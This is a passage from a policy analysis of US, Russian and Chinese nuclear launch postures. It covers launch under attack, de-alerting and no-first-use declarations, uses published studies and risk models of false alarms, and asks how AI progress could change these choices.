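James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed a middle course in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The president could order retaliation during the alert but delay it by a few hours. Bombers would take off at once, while submarines and any surviving silo missiles would fire when the delay ran out. The president would cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, but it would stand if the president died in a real attack.

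| President's choice | The attack is real | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation includes the silo missiles | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Give no order yet | Retaliation depends on someone with authority surviving | A close call |
| Decide under attack | Retaliation goes ahead even if the president dies, without the silo missiles that the attack destroyed | The president cancels the order |

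Winnefeld proposes the delayed order for a president who is unsure of the attack and fears that nobody will be left to retaliate later. A president who was certain of the attack could still launch immediately.

The danger, shown in the bottom right of the table, is that retaliation ordered after a false warning goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so a president who lost contact with the forces could not stop them from starting a war. Winnefeld considers the odds of this minuscule, because it takes a false warning, an order to retaliate, and then the loss of either the command system or the president with no successor at hand. That is reasonable if the failures have separate causes, but a hacker who could plant a false warning might also be able to block the cancellation, and AI will make hackers more capable. A safe version would need a cancellation channel that shares no software or equipment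 with the warning system.

Dumbacher thinks the US military is unlikely to adopt the idea, because of problems with deterrence and with reassuring allies.

### How many silo missiles would survive?

Whether a president can wait to retaliate depends on what forces would survive the attack. In *Launch Under Attack*, a March 2023 article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how many of the 400 US silo missiles would survive a Russian strike. They modelled attacks with one, two and three warheads per silo, and an attack using every ballistic missile Russia has deployed, which came to three or four warheads per silo. They simulated each attack 10,000 times, using published data on missile accuracy and how much blast a silo can withstand.

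The model favoured Russia by assuming that no missile fails, no warhead is a dud, and no explosion disturbs the warheads arriving behind it. Even so, about 205 US missiles survived the smallest attack and about 102 survived the largest. Montoya's undergraduate thesis *No Winning Moves* (2021), an earlier version of the work, estimated that between 132 and 225 would survive a Russian strike that also hit refineries, ports and the power grid.

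The number of surviving missiles depends more on Russian accuracy than it appears to. One warhead per silo destroyed about half of the missiles. If every further warhead had been as effective, only about 40 would have survived the largest attack. In the simulation, 102 survived, presumably because a planner uses the best warheads first and because warheads from the same missile cannot land very far apart. If Russia improved its weaker warheads, which AI might help it do, the number that survive could fall by more than half.

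Montoya and Kemp argue that the 102 missiles left after an all-out attack would be enough. If the United States launched all 400 of its missiles on warning, it would need about 300 for Russia's nuclear forces, with two for each of 126 silos and four for each of twelve bases. That would leave 100 for other targets, such as leadership and industry. If it waited until after an all-out attack, Russia's silos would be empty and not worth hitting, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover those other targets.

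That calculation works only if Russia launches all its missiles. In the smallest attack, Russia would use 400 warheads and keep nearly 1,000 on its other missiles, so many of its silos would still be worth hitting. The United States would have 205 silo missiles and its submarines to use against them. It would be in a weaker position than Montoya and Kemp describe, but attacking it would still be very dangerous for Russia.

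They also argue that launching early gains nothing in a real attack, because the United States would retaliate anyway, so the option changes the outcome only when the warning is false. They add that it cannot reduce the number of warheads that land. This is true of missiles already in flight, but if Russia held some back, a prompt launch might destroy a few of them in their silos, which is why supporters of damage limitation value speed.

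Montoya and Kemp favor giving up launch under attack. They cite three former heads of US Strategic Command who argued for the same change, Generals Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright.

### The case for keeping the option

Adam Lowther of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, replied in the same magazine with *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They object that launch under attack is an option and not a doctrine, since nothing obliges a president to use it. They say its main purpose is to create doubt, because a Russian leader who orders a strike cannot know whether the warheads will hit full or empty silos.

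Without that doubt, Lowther and Williams argue, Russia could use a tactic called "shoot, look, shoot", firing one wave, checking by satellite which silos had survived, and firing again at those. Suppose each warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. Firing two at each of 400 silos takes 800 warheads and leaves about 100 missiles. Firing one at each silo, looking, and then firing one at each of the roughly 200 that survived also leaves about 100 missiles, but takes only about 600 warheads. Russia could keep the other 200 in reserve or use them elsewhere.

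Lowther and Williams also argue that the silos remain important even though the United States has submarines and bombers. Only a small portion of the submarines are at sea at any time, and an enemy could attack those with ordinary torpedoes. Cruise missiles with conventional warheads could destroy the submarines in port and the bombers on the ground, as well as radars and command posts. The bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, and crews would need time to load their weapons. Lowther and Williams expect Russia to try such an attack only after building far more warheads than the United States has. When they wrote, New START's limits still prohibited such a buildup, at least formally.

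They point out that later checks have caught every past false alarm, and that engineers have used those errors to improve the system. This is a fair defence of the people who run it, but several decades without a disaster cannot show that the risk is small enough to accept.

Their argument about attacking in stages is much stronger against de-alerting than against a change of orders. They say the tactic is possible only if the missiles are off alert, and they assume that giving up launch under attack means taking them off alert, because nothing else would demonstrate the commitment. But the United States does not need to convince Russia, because the main benefit, fewer launches on false warnings, comes from what its own officers do.

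If the missiles stay ready, the first explosions show that the attack is real. A second wave of Russian ICBMs would then take about half an hour to arrive, on top of the time spent looking, so the president could fire the surviving missiles first. There would be less time to fire if the second wave came from submarines near the coast, or if the first wave had killed the president. If the president had been killed, Winnefeld's delayed order would help because retaliation would not depend on finding a successor.

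Most of the doubt would also remain. Even if the United States gave up launch under attack, its 400 missiles could still leave their silos within minutes and the president would be free to ignore the policy, so a Russian planner would be reckless to risk the country's survival on the policy holding.

Lowther and Williams are more convincing about ports and airfields. Montoya and Kemp count about 1,000 submarine warheads among the surviving US forces, a figure that appears to include those on submarines in port. The simulation also counts surviving missiles whether or not anyone could still fire them. The United States controls its silos from 45 launch centres, and if Russia destroyed those, the surviving missiles would depend on orders from an aircraft. These are good reasons to expect a smaller retaliation than Montoya and Kemp do. But they do not show that Russia could escape retaliation,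 because it would still have to find and sink every submarine at sea.

Pentagon officials offered another defence of launch under attack in workshops for the Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* (2022). They said that Russia would attack the silos only during a major war, when US submarines and bombers would already have dispersed, so the president would not feel pressed to launch. They also said that in peacetime, everyone from the warning centre to the White House would suspect that a warning was mistaken. If the officials are right, a president should hardly ever use the option, and its remaining value is the doubt it creates in Moscow.

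The study recommends that officers include "no immediate nuclear response" as an explicit choice whenever they present a president with nuclear options, and that presidents watch realistic exercises. Both steps are inexpensive and would help whether or not the United States keeps launch under attack.

Both sides want a force that can survive a first strike without anyone having to rush the decision to launch. Lowther and Williams suggest mobile missiles, more buried facilities, and bombers dispersed on alert. Mobile missiles would do the most to solve the problem, but nobody at the Carnegie workshops thought them politically or economically feasible, given that replacement of the current missiles is due to begin in 2029.

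### Russia and China

The United States can wait before launching more easily than its rivals can. Chambers and colleagues noted in 2019 that several administrations had kept the ability to launch under attack without relying on it. Dumbacher, writing during Trump's second term, thought further reform was unlikely. Britain and France have no silo-based missiles, so they have little use for launching under attack.

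Russia has more to lose by waiting, because it depends heavily on land-based missiles and, as Chambers and colleagues note, keeps most of its mobile forces in garrison or port in peacetime. Its Perimeter system partly offsets this risk by allowing retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or its allies' territory. Like the United States, it relies on two different types of sensor to confirm an attack before launching, according to Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

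China is moving towards launching on warning. For decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that it is now "likely adopting" what Chinese writers call early warning counterstrike, which the Pentagon equates with launch on warning. A Chinese military textbook explicitly described such a counterstrike in 2013. The 2020 edition dropped the passage but called for keeping missiles on relatively high alert. Cheng suspects that China wants faster forces without committing to launch before impact.

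China's equipment also suggests that it is preparing to launch under attack. It has large warning radars and is believed to have three warning satellites. The Pentagon says the satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession, practice it would need for launching its silo-based missiles rapidly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon expects China to keep refining this capability and training for it until the end of the decade.

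China has not confirmed any of this. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control mentions improving early warning and rapid response, but *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026) notes that this falls short of the Pentagon's claim.

There is also less evidence that China's missiles are ready than that its sensors are. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of about 320 new silos, but Korda and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, who monitor the sites by satellite, have not found enough evidence to confirm this. Cheng cites an estimate that only 24 Chinese warheads are mounted on missiles. China can probably detect an attack in time to respond, but if so few of its missiles carry warheads, it may be able to fire only a small part of its force before the attack lands.

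How China would guard against false alarms is less clear. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably has no firm rule that two types of sensor must agree, although it has built both. Chinese researchers are more interested in using AI to merge data from many sensors into one assessment, which can filter out noise and save time. But a commander who sees a score of 97 percent may not know whether the radar detected anything, or whether one faulty satellite produced most of the score. Richter and Tom infer this from technical papers and military writing, and admit that the rules for launch are hard to know.

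China's fear of the United States is driving much of the change. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the growth of the arsenal above all to worries that US counterforce and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. AI has added to those worries. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that AI could help the US locate China's missiles. A government with this fear is unlikely to give up launch on warning just as it gains the ability. A rule that satellites and radar must separately confirm an attack would be easier to accept, because China could still launch on warning.

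### If AI finds the submarines

As long as US submarines stay hidden, the United States loses little by waiting. It might lose most of its silo missiles, but it could still devastate the attacker, and it would avoid starting a war over a false warning. AI could make false warnings harder to recognise. Dumbacher considers inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system to be the key AI risk to nuclear forces. No real nuclear missile attack has ever been recorded for a warning model to learn from, and Dumbacher notes that good training data are hard to produce.

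If AI can locate a country's submarines, waiting out an attack before retaliating becomes much more dangerous. An attacker that could sink them all would still have to destroy the silo missiles before they were launched. Preventing launch under attack is the first of Pimpale's six requirements for a disarming strike, and a country that had given up that option would have met the requirement for the attacker.

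However, the option to launch under attack may not offer much protection against an attacker with decisive AI. It depends on warning sensors and communications, which such an attacker would try to blind or corrupt. Montoya and Kemp note that ground-based lasers could disable warning satellites, and that current US sensors cannot detect cruise missiles or hypersonic vehicles. The option would help most against a rival that was very good at finding submarines but much worse at interfering with warning systems. That combination is possible, since hiding hundreds of missile launches from both satellites and radar would be extremely hard, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

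More accurate conventional weapons would complicate the choice further. The Carnegie study warned that Russia or China might be able to destroy US silos with non-nuclear missiles within a couple of decades. A president who waited for a nuclear explosion before responding would lose the silo missiles, and the explosion might never come. But launching before such an attack landed would make even less sense than launching under attack does now, because the president would be starting a nuclear war to save missiles.

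Montoya and Kemp say the United States could reinstate launch under attack if its submarines became vulnerable. A president could reissue the orders in a day, though staff might need weeks or months of practice. Knowing when to reinstate it would be harder, because a rival could get better at tracking submarines without US intelligence noticing. Doing so during a crisis could also look like preparation for war.

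If the United States gives up launch under attack, it should therefore maintain its warning sensors and decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider. Examples include a large new network of seabed sensors and signs that a rival had followed a submarine on patrol. These steps would not catch every change, but they would be better than relying on a president to notice in time.

The dilemma is worst for countries that are behind in AI. The United States leads now, so it is less likely than Russia or China to suffer a disarming strike made possible by AI, and it risks less by giving up launch under attack. For the same reason, an agreement by all three to give it up would become harder to reach as the US lead grew. A US decision to give it up would also do little to reassure China, which fears an American first strike and has much less reason to fear American retaliation.

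### Its worth on each course

If AI progress is slow, giving up launch under attack is worthwhile for the United States. Its submarines stay hidden, many of its silo missiles would probably survive an attack, and the president can make the change alone within months. The benefit is modest if false alarms are as unlikely to reach a launch decision as the Pentagon believes, but the drawbacks are modest too. Russia and China would take a bigger risk by doing the same, at least while so many of their mobile missiles sit in garrison.

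Giving up launch under attack would be most valuable if AI is powerful but not decisive, because leaders would have more reason to distrust a warning and every major power would still have enough surviving weapons to retaliate. But governments may also be least willing to give up the option in this case, because they will not know whether a rival's next advance will be decisive. For China, requiring two types of sensor to confirm an attack separately would provide part of the benefit and is a more realistic request.

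With decisive AI, the value of giving up launch under attack depends on which state has the advantage. The leading state can give up the option at little risk to itself, but this doesn't reduce the larger danger that its frightened rivals will launch on a false warning. A state that is behind could remove one of the last obstacles to a disarming strike against it by giving up the option. It would do better to keep the option while making its weapons harder to find and its command system harder to destroy. It might also adopt a delayed order like Winnefeld's, provided it expects some of its weapons to survive the delay.

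## Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting physically limits how quickly missiles can be launched, whereas giving up launch under attack restricts what a leader may choose to do. If technicians had taken the warheads off the silo missiles, a president could not fire them for days, even with good reason.

De-alerting protects against a leader who panics. It also protects against a rogue crew or a hacker, whom a change of policy would not stop. But it stays in force during a real attack, which leaves the missiles exposed to the "shoot, look, shoot" tactic.

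### Ways to slow a launch

A state can add delay almost anywhere between the order and the launch. The times below are rough estimates because they depend on how many crews and vehicles a state keeps for the job.

| Step | Delay it adds | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules make crews wait or get a second confirmation | Minutes to hours | No |
| Submarines patrol far from the rival's coast | None before launch, but 15 to 20 minutes of extra flight | Only if the submarines reveal where they are |
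| Submarine crews stand at lower readiness | Hours to days | No |
| Technicians set a safety switch in each silo | Hours for the first missiles, a day or more for all | Only with inspectors or sensors in the silos |
| Technicians remove a guidance unit or another part | About a day for the first missiles, days or weeks for all | Only with inspectors or sensors in the silos |
| Engineers pile earth on the silo lids | Hours to days | Yes, by satellite |
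| Crews unload bombers and store the weapons | About a day | Mostly, by satellite |
| Crews remove missile warheads and store them elsewhere | Days for the first missiles, weeks or months for all | Yes, with inspectors |

To see where the delays come from, suppose a state has set the safety switches in 400 silos and has 40 teams to reset them. If each team needs three hours per silo, including the drive, the first 40 missiles are ready after three hours and the last 40 after 30 hours.

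Steps that can be reversed quickly are mostly hard for a rival to check. A government can still use them to protect itself from its own mistakes, but to reassure a rival it has to accept inspectors or choose a step that takes longer to reverse, which tends to be easier to check.

Some states have already accepted such delays. Britain announced in 1998 that its missile submarine on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and still deterred attack, though it is now moving toward keeping more warheads on missiles.

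### The bombers of 1991

The best precedent is President George H. W. Bush's decision on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, to take all US strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II silo missiles off alert. Since the late 1950s, crews had lived beside bombers loaded with nuclear weapons, ready to take off within about 15 minutes. After Bush's order, they unloaded the bombers and put the weapons in storage. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert and promising to keep bomber weapons in storage.

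Both leaders acted without first negotiating a treaty, and the main steps took days. But they chose weapons that were easy to take off alert. The Minuteman II missiles were due for retirement under an arms control treaty, and the Soviet Union had not usually kept loaded bombers on alert. The United States did take a real risk, since bombers without ready crews are easy to destroy on the ground, but the risk was tolerable because its submarines were at sea.

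The years since then are some evidence against the fear that countries will rush de-alerted forces back to alert. When Putin announced a "special regime" of duty for Russia's nuclear forces in February 2022, the United States did not put its bombers back on daily alert. But it had little need to, because it still had hundreds of silo missiles ready to fire.

### Four false alarms

De-alerting is mainly a remedy for false alarms. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for the RAND research institute, describes four well-known ones.

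- In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into NORAD's computers, and screens showed a large Soviet attack.
- In June 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD reported incoming missiles. Some US bomber crews started their engines.
- In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for a launch of US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction.
- In January 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from a US submarine. Boris Yeltsin's aides brought the president the briefcase used to authorise a launch.

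Requiring satellites and radar to agree would screen out an error like the one in 1983. It cannot catch a fault in the system that carries the sensors' reports, such as the 1980 chip failure. It also fails when a real event looks like an attack to both kinds of sensor. Barrett gives the example of a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, which would produce the same heat as a nuclear one and follow much the same path.

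### How often might a false alarm start a war?

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch on a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that nuclear power engineers use to trace which combinations of failures cause a disaster. In their model, a launch requires a false alarm, screening that fails to catch it, and a leader who decides to fire. The model multiplies the chances of the steps along each path to a launch, then adds the results.

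Barrett and colleagues treat alarms as random events that arrive at a steady average rate, and take the rates from US records for 1977 to 1983. In those years a sensor system reported something suspicious between 43 and 255 times a year, and officers held a conference to check each report. More serious alarms, usually those that a second type of sensor seemed to confirm, led to a higher-level conference. There were two of these conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. At the third level, the president decides whether to launch. The Norwegian rocket was the only false alarm that Barrett and colleagues knew had reached this level in either country.

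False alarms are harder to screen out during a crisis. US officers once gave intelligence about an enemy's intentions as much weight as a satellite or radar report, so high tension and one faulty sensor could have convinced them that an attack was under way. They might also have mistaken a sensor failure for sabotage. In the model, a low-level alarm therefore becomes dangerous during a crisis if officers cannot explain it before they run out of time to decide.

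The average time needed to explain an alarm is most likely 3.5 minutes. Under the model's assumption that explanation times are exponentially distributed, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is exp(−w/3.5). At the average rate of 1977 to 1983, a three-week crisis would bring about eight low-level alarms in each country. With 20 minutes to decide, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one of the eight would still be unexplained at the deadline, whereas with three minutes, three or four probably would be.

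Submarines near a coast matter so much because, in the model, a missile launched from one leaves US leaders a few minutes at best to decide, and Russian leaders almost no time.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that the chance of a US-Russian crisis is most likely 2 percent a year and at most 6 percent, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. That averages about 14 hours of crisis a year. In the main version of their model, those 14 hours account for about half of the total risk.

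The main version allows for a launch in calm times as well as in a crisis. Its median estimate is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. A second version assumes that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times. Its median is 0.3 percent, with a range of 0.001 to 5 percent.

They then tested two remedies. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, had suggested taking missiles on and off alert in secret, so that an attacker could never tell when to strike. David Mosher and colleagues at RAND had proposed keeping submarines so far away that their missiles would take as long as ICBMs to arrive. The table gives the median yearly chance of a mistaken launch.

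| Measure | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines away | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Lowering the alert level of its missiles protects a country from its own mistakes, whereas moving its submarines away mostly gives the other country more time to respond. If Russia had been confident in 1995 that US submarines were thousands of kilometres away, the Norwegian rocket would have looked much less like an attack. But Russia would have to believe this, and proving a submarine's location makes it easier to attack. Barrett and colleagues point out that a dishonest government could also promise to keep its submarines away and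 then use the promise to prepare a surprise attack.

The yearly percentages are not very reliable on their own. Nobody has ever launched on a false alarm, so the model initially treats every probability of launch as equally likely, then adjusts for the one time a leader faced the decision and did not fire. The resulting average chance that a leader would launch on a top-level false alarm is one in three in calm times and one in two during a crisis. Both seem far too high, at least for the United States. But the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, and its alarm rates are more than 40 years old because NORAD stopped publishing them.

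The absence of a mistaken launch so far puts a loose ceiling on the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one was enough to reject, with 95 percent confidence, a best estimate above 8 percent a year. Repeating the calculation for the 51 years to 2026 lowers the ceiling to just under 6 percent.

The comparison between measures is more useful, but it covers only the benefits. The calculation assumes that rivals cannot detect when missiles are off alert, and it leaves out any increase in the risk of a deliberate attack.

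### How AI could change the odds

A much simpler formula captures the main idea:

P = 1 − exp(−λq)

Here λ is the number of serious false alarms a year, q is the chance that one of them leads to a launch, and P is the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year. If λ is 1 and q is 0.01, P is about 1 percent, close to the median in the main version. The chance of at least one mistaken launch over ten years is then about 9.5 percent. The other rows are invented cases that show how AI could raise or lower the risk.

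| Case | λ | q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| AI screens out half the alarms | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| AI screens out four fifths, but leaders trust the rest far more | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0% |
| Fakes and hacking double the alarms, and haste doubles the chance of launch | 2 | 0.02 | 3.9% |
| The same, but de-alerting prevents nine in ten launches | 2 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

Work on using AI to reduce λ has already begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real ones, or detect a failing sensor. Fault detection would have been valuable in 1980 if it had covered the computers as well as the sensors.

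The effect on q is harder to predict. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and fears that the speed AI makes possible will erode human oversight. Agahi adds that software good at spotting launches may lack the political context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

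The third row of the table is a danger even if the AI works well. Officers who have not seen a false alarm for five years may not doubt their screens the way officers who see one every week learn to. The fault-tree model shows a similar effect, but for a purely statistical reason. Fewer past false alarms leave less evidence that officers will catch the next one, so halving λ cuts the total risk by less than half.

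Both formulas also assume that false alarms arrive at random, but hackers can choose when to cause one. Someone who wanted to start a war between two rivals, or just to cause chaos, would plant a false warning during a crisis.

De-alerting lowers q whatever caused the alarm, and a delay of a few hours would give almost all the protection against false alarms that a delay of several weeks would. On the exponential curve, fewer than one in 5,000 ordinary alarms would remain unexplained after half an hour. A hacker might keep up a false picture of an attack for longer, but not past the time when the warheads should have landed.

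### The race back to alert

Opponents of de-alerting worry most that a crisis would start a race to make missiles ready again, which could lead to war even though neither side may have wanted one. Each side would have a reason to start early, for fear that the other would get ready first. If satellites or spies detected crews preparing the missiles, the rival would take this as preparation for an attack. Whichever side finished first would then have a brief chance to strike while the other's missiles still could not fire.

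The danger depends heavily on the method. Suppose the United States removed the warheads from its 400 silo missiles and stored them at its three missile bases. An attacker might then need only a dozen warheads, four for each base, to destroy the stored warheads, instead of about 800 to destroy the missiles in their silos. A state that had secretly prepared 20 missiles would have a strong incentive to use them.

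Safety switches are much less dangerous because the missiles and warheads stay in their silos. Suppose two states each have the 40 teams from the earlier example, and each team can make one missile ready every three hours. A state that starts six hours late falls 80 missiles behind. Even with three warheads on each missile, those 80 carry only 240 warheads, well short of the 800 needed.

The first reply to the objection is to stagger the steps. States would lower and restore readiness in small stages, so that no single day's lead could decide a war. They could also give some missiles a launch delay of an hour and others a day.

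The second reply is to keep a survivable force ready throughout. With enough armed submarines at sea, a state that lost the race to re-alert could still retaliate, so the winner would gain little by attacking. The submarines would have to patrol far from the rival's coast, or they would bring back the short warning times that de-alerting was meant to address.

The two replies work well for the United States but less well for Russia and even less well for China, because both countries rely more on land-based missiles and have less confidence in their submarines. Verification is also a problem. Barrett and colleagues say a major reason governments have not adopted several de-alerting measures is that it is hard to check alert levels and to notice when a rival raises them again.

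AI software could help with that problem by comparing thousands of satellite images and detecting maintenance trucks heading for the silos, which would give a rival hours of warning that it lacks today. But the same software would undermine Podvig's plan, which works only if nobody can tell when missiles are off alert. If one side learned to tell before the other did, it could strike while the other's missiles were off alert.

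### The Chicago and Rome declarations

Two gatherings of Nobel laureates have addressed how much time leaders have for nuclear decisions. According to the University of Chicago, 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), which came out of a meeting in Chicago that July. The declaration did not mention alert levels, but it called for more time to judge whether information is reliable and whether to use force. It also called for nuclear powers to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons, which would end the US president's sole authority to order their use.

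A second assembly met at the Vatican in July 2026. Its declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), known as the Rome Declaration, asks nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. These requests appear in a long list near the end, and the declaration doesn't specify which missiles they cover or how much delay to add. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) led instead with the call for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations.

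Nikita Gryazin makes a more practical case in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary on the declaration. Gryazin argues that AI, cyberattacks and new space systems shorten the time for decisions and make it harder to tell a malfunction from a real attack, so risk reduction should deliberately give decision-makers more time. Gryazin lists de-alerting first, ahead of hotlines, military contacts and advance notice of exercises. Governments already know how to take these measures, while a treaty on AI would take years to negotiate.

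Decision time is a good measure of how well a step guards against false alarms. A country that takes its missiles off high alert gives up the option to fire them before an incoming missile hits, but gains no extra time before impact. Losing that option helps only if a leader would have used it badly. The country's rival more clearly gains time. If Russia could confirm that US silo missiles needed three hours to launch, its officers could dismiss any report that those missiles had taken off without warning. Gryazin treats decision time as a shared interest, which is right in this case, but the benefit depends on verification.

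### What US law allows

US law restricts lowering the alert level of silo missiles. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, forbids the Pentagon from reducing the "responsiveness or alert status" of the ICBM force, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* notes that earlier acts barred the use of annual funds to cut the missiles' numbers or readiness.

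It is less clear whether the ban on lowering alert is permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the 2026 act wrote two permanent minimums into the US Code: 400 deployed ICBMs and 450 launch facilities. But the alert clause came from a House provision, which the House Armed Services Committee described as a limit on funds for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) reports that the final act adopted the House provision and added a permanent minimum.

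This suggests that Congress has to renew the ban on de-alerting each year, and it seems to want to. Both armed services committees included the ban in their bills for fiscal year 2027. In its summary of the House bill, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes only the 400-missile minimum as existing law, but in its summary of the Senate bill, it describes both the minimum and the ban that way. A president who wanted to de-alert silo missiles would be wise to assume that Congress has to agree.

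The ban covers only ICBMs. Without asking Congress, a president could order submarines to patrol farther from Russia and China, and could probably also give up launch under attack, since the missiles would stay on alert. Opponents might argue that giving up launch under attack still reduces the force's "responsiveness".

### Which steps suit which course of AI

With slow AI progress, adding a delay of a few hours to the launch of US silo missiles would be safe, because the submarines would stay hidden. The extra benefit would be modest if the United States had already given up launch under attack, and the change would require a fight with Congress. Moving submarines back is the better first step. It needs no treaty, and it alone cut the estimated risk by almost half in the main version of the fault-tree model. Removing warheads would add little protection against false alarms and would make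 a race to return missiles to alert more dangerous.

Short launch delays are most useful if AI is powerful but not decisive, for the same reasons as giving up launch under attack. AI might also make alert levels easier to check, which would help states that wanted an agreement. But better tracking of missile trucks and submarines would make both Russia and China more anxious to keep their missiles ready. They might accept at most a delay of an hour or two on some silo missiles, if the United States did the same and kept its submarines at a distance.

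With decisive AI, de-alerting could be disastrous for a state that has fallen behind. Its rival might see exactly which missiles could not fire and could strike before crews reached them. If the missiles were disabled only by safety switches, the weaker state could put them back on alert in a day or so. Returning warheads from storage might take months, which is longer than a window of vulnerability takes to open.

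The leading state could take its silo missiles off high alert at little risk, but this would not reassure its rivals much if it could still disarm them with other weapons. Pulling its submarines back would address a more specific fear, since a missile from a nearby submarine is one of the few weapons that could destroy silos or kill leaders before a rival had time to respond. Rivals would still have to trust what the leading state told them about where its submarines were.

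## No-first-use and sole-purpose declarations

A government can also try to reassure its rivals without changing its nuclear forces, by announcing when it would use nuclear weapons. People often confuse the two main kinds of announcement, no-first-use and sole-purpose declarations.

A no-first-use declaration is a government's promise not to use nuclear weapons before its enemy does, so a historian could say after a war whether the government had kept it. In a sole-purpose declaration, a state says that it has nuclear weapons only to deter or respond to nuclear attack, which leaves room for argument about when it may use them.

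The difference between no-first-use and sole-purpose declarations matters most to a state that is losing its nuclear missiles to conventional strikes or cyberattacks. It may lose them all within a day, before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. A no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response even then. If the state has instead made a sole-purpose declaration, its leaders could argue that the attacker is preparing for a nuclear strike and that they can now deter it only by firing a few nuclear missiles. The attacker would call this an excuse, and the declaration's wording would not settle the dispute.

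| Situation | No first use | Sole purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy nuclear weapon has exploded on the state's territory | Allows nuclear use | Allows nuclear use |
| Sensors report nuclear missiles on their way | Allows it on most readings | Allows it |
| The enemy seems about to launch nuclear missiles | Forbids it | Open to argument |
| Conventional or cyber attacks are destroying the state's nuclear missiles | Forbids it | Open to argument |
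| The state is losing a conventional war, but its nuclear forces are safe | Forbids it | Forbids it |

Neither declaration does much to reduce the danger of false alarms, because a state that launches under attack would say that its enemy had already used nuclear weapons by firing them. If the warning was false, the state would have started a nuclear war while believing it had kept its promise.

### What governments have promised

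On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, and it has repeated the pledge ever since. In 1994, China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. China proposed a similar treaty among the five recognised nuclear powers in 2024, but the United States did not take it up.

Some Chinese officers have questioned whether the pledge should hold if conventional weapons threatened China's nuclear forces. A 2004 textbook for the missile force discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats in such a case. In 2005 General Zhu Chenghu told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if US precision weapons hit its territory, but the government called this his personal opinion. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that China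 would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces. China has never added an exception for such attacks to its official policy.

After its 1998 nuclear tests, India promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The official version of the policy, from 2003, allows their use only in response to a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, or to a major chemical or biological attack. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the future of the policy "depends on the circumstances". Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces than India, has refused to make the same promise.

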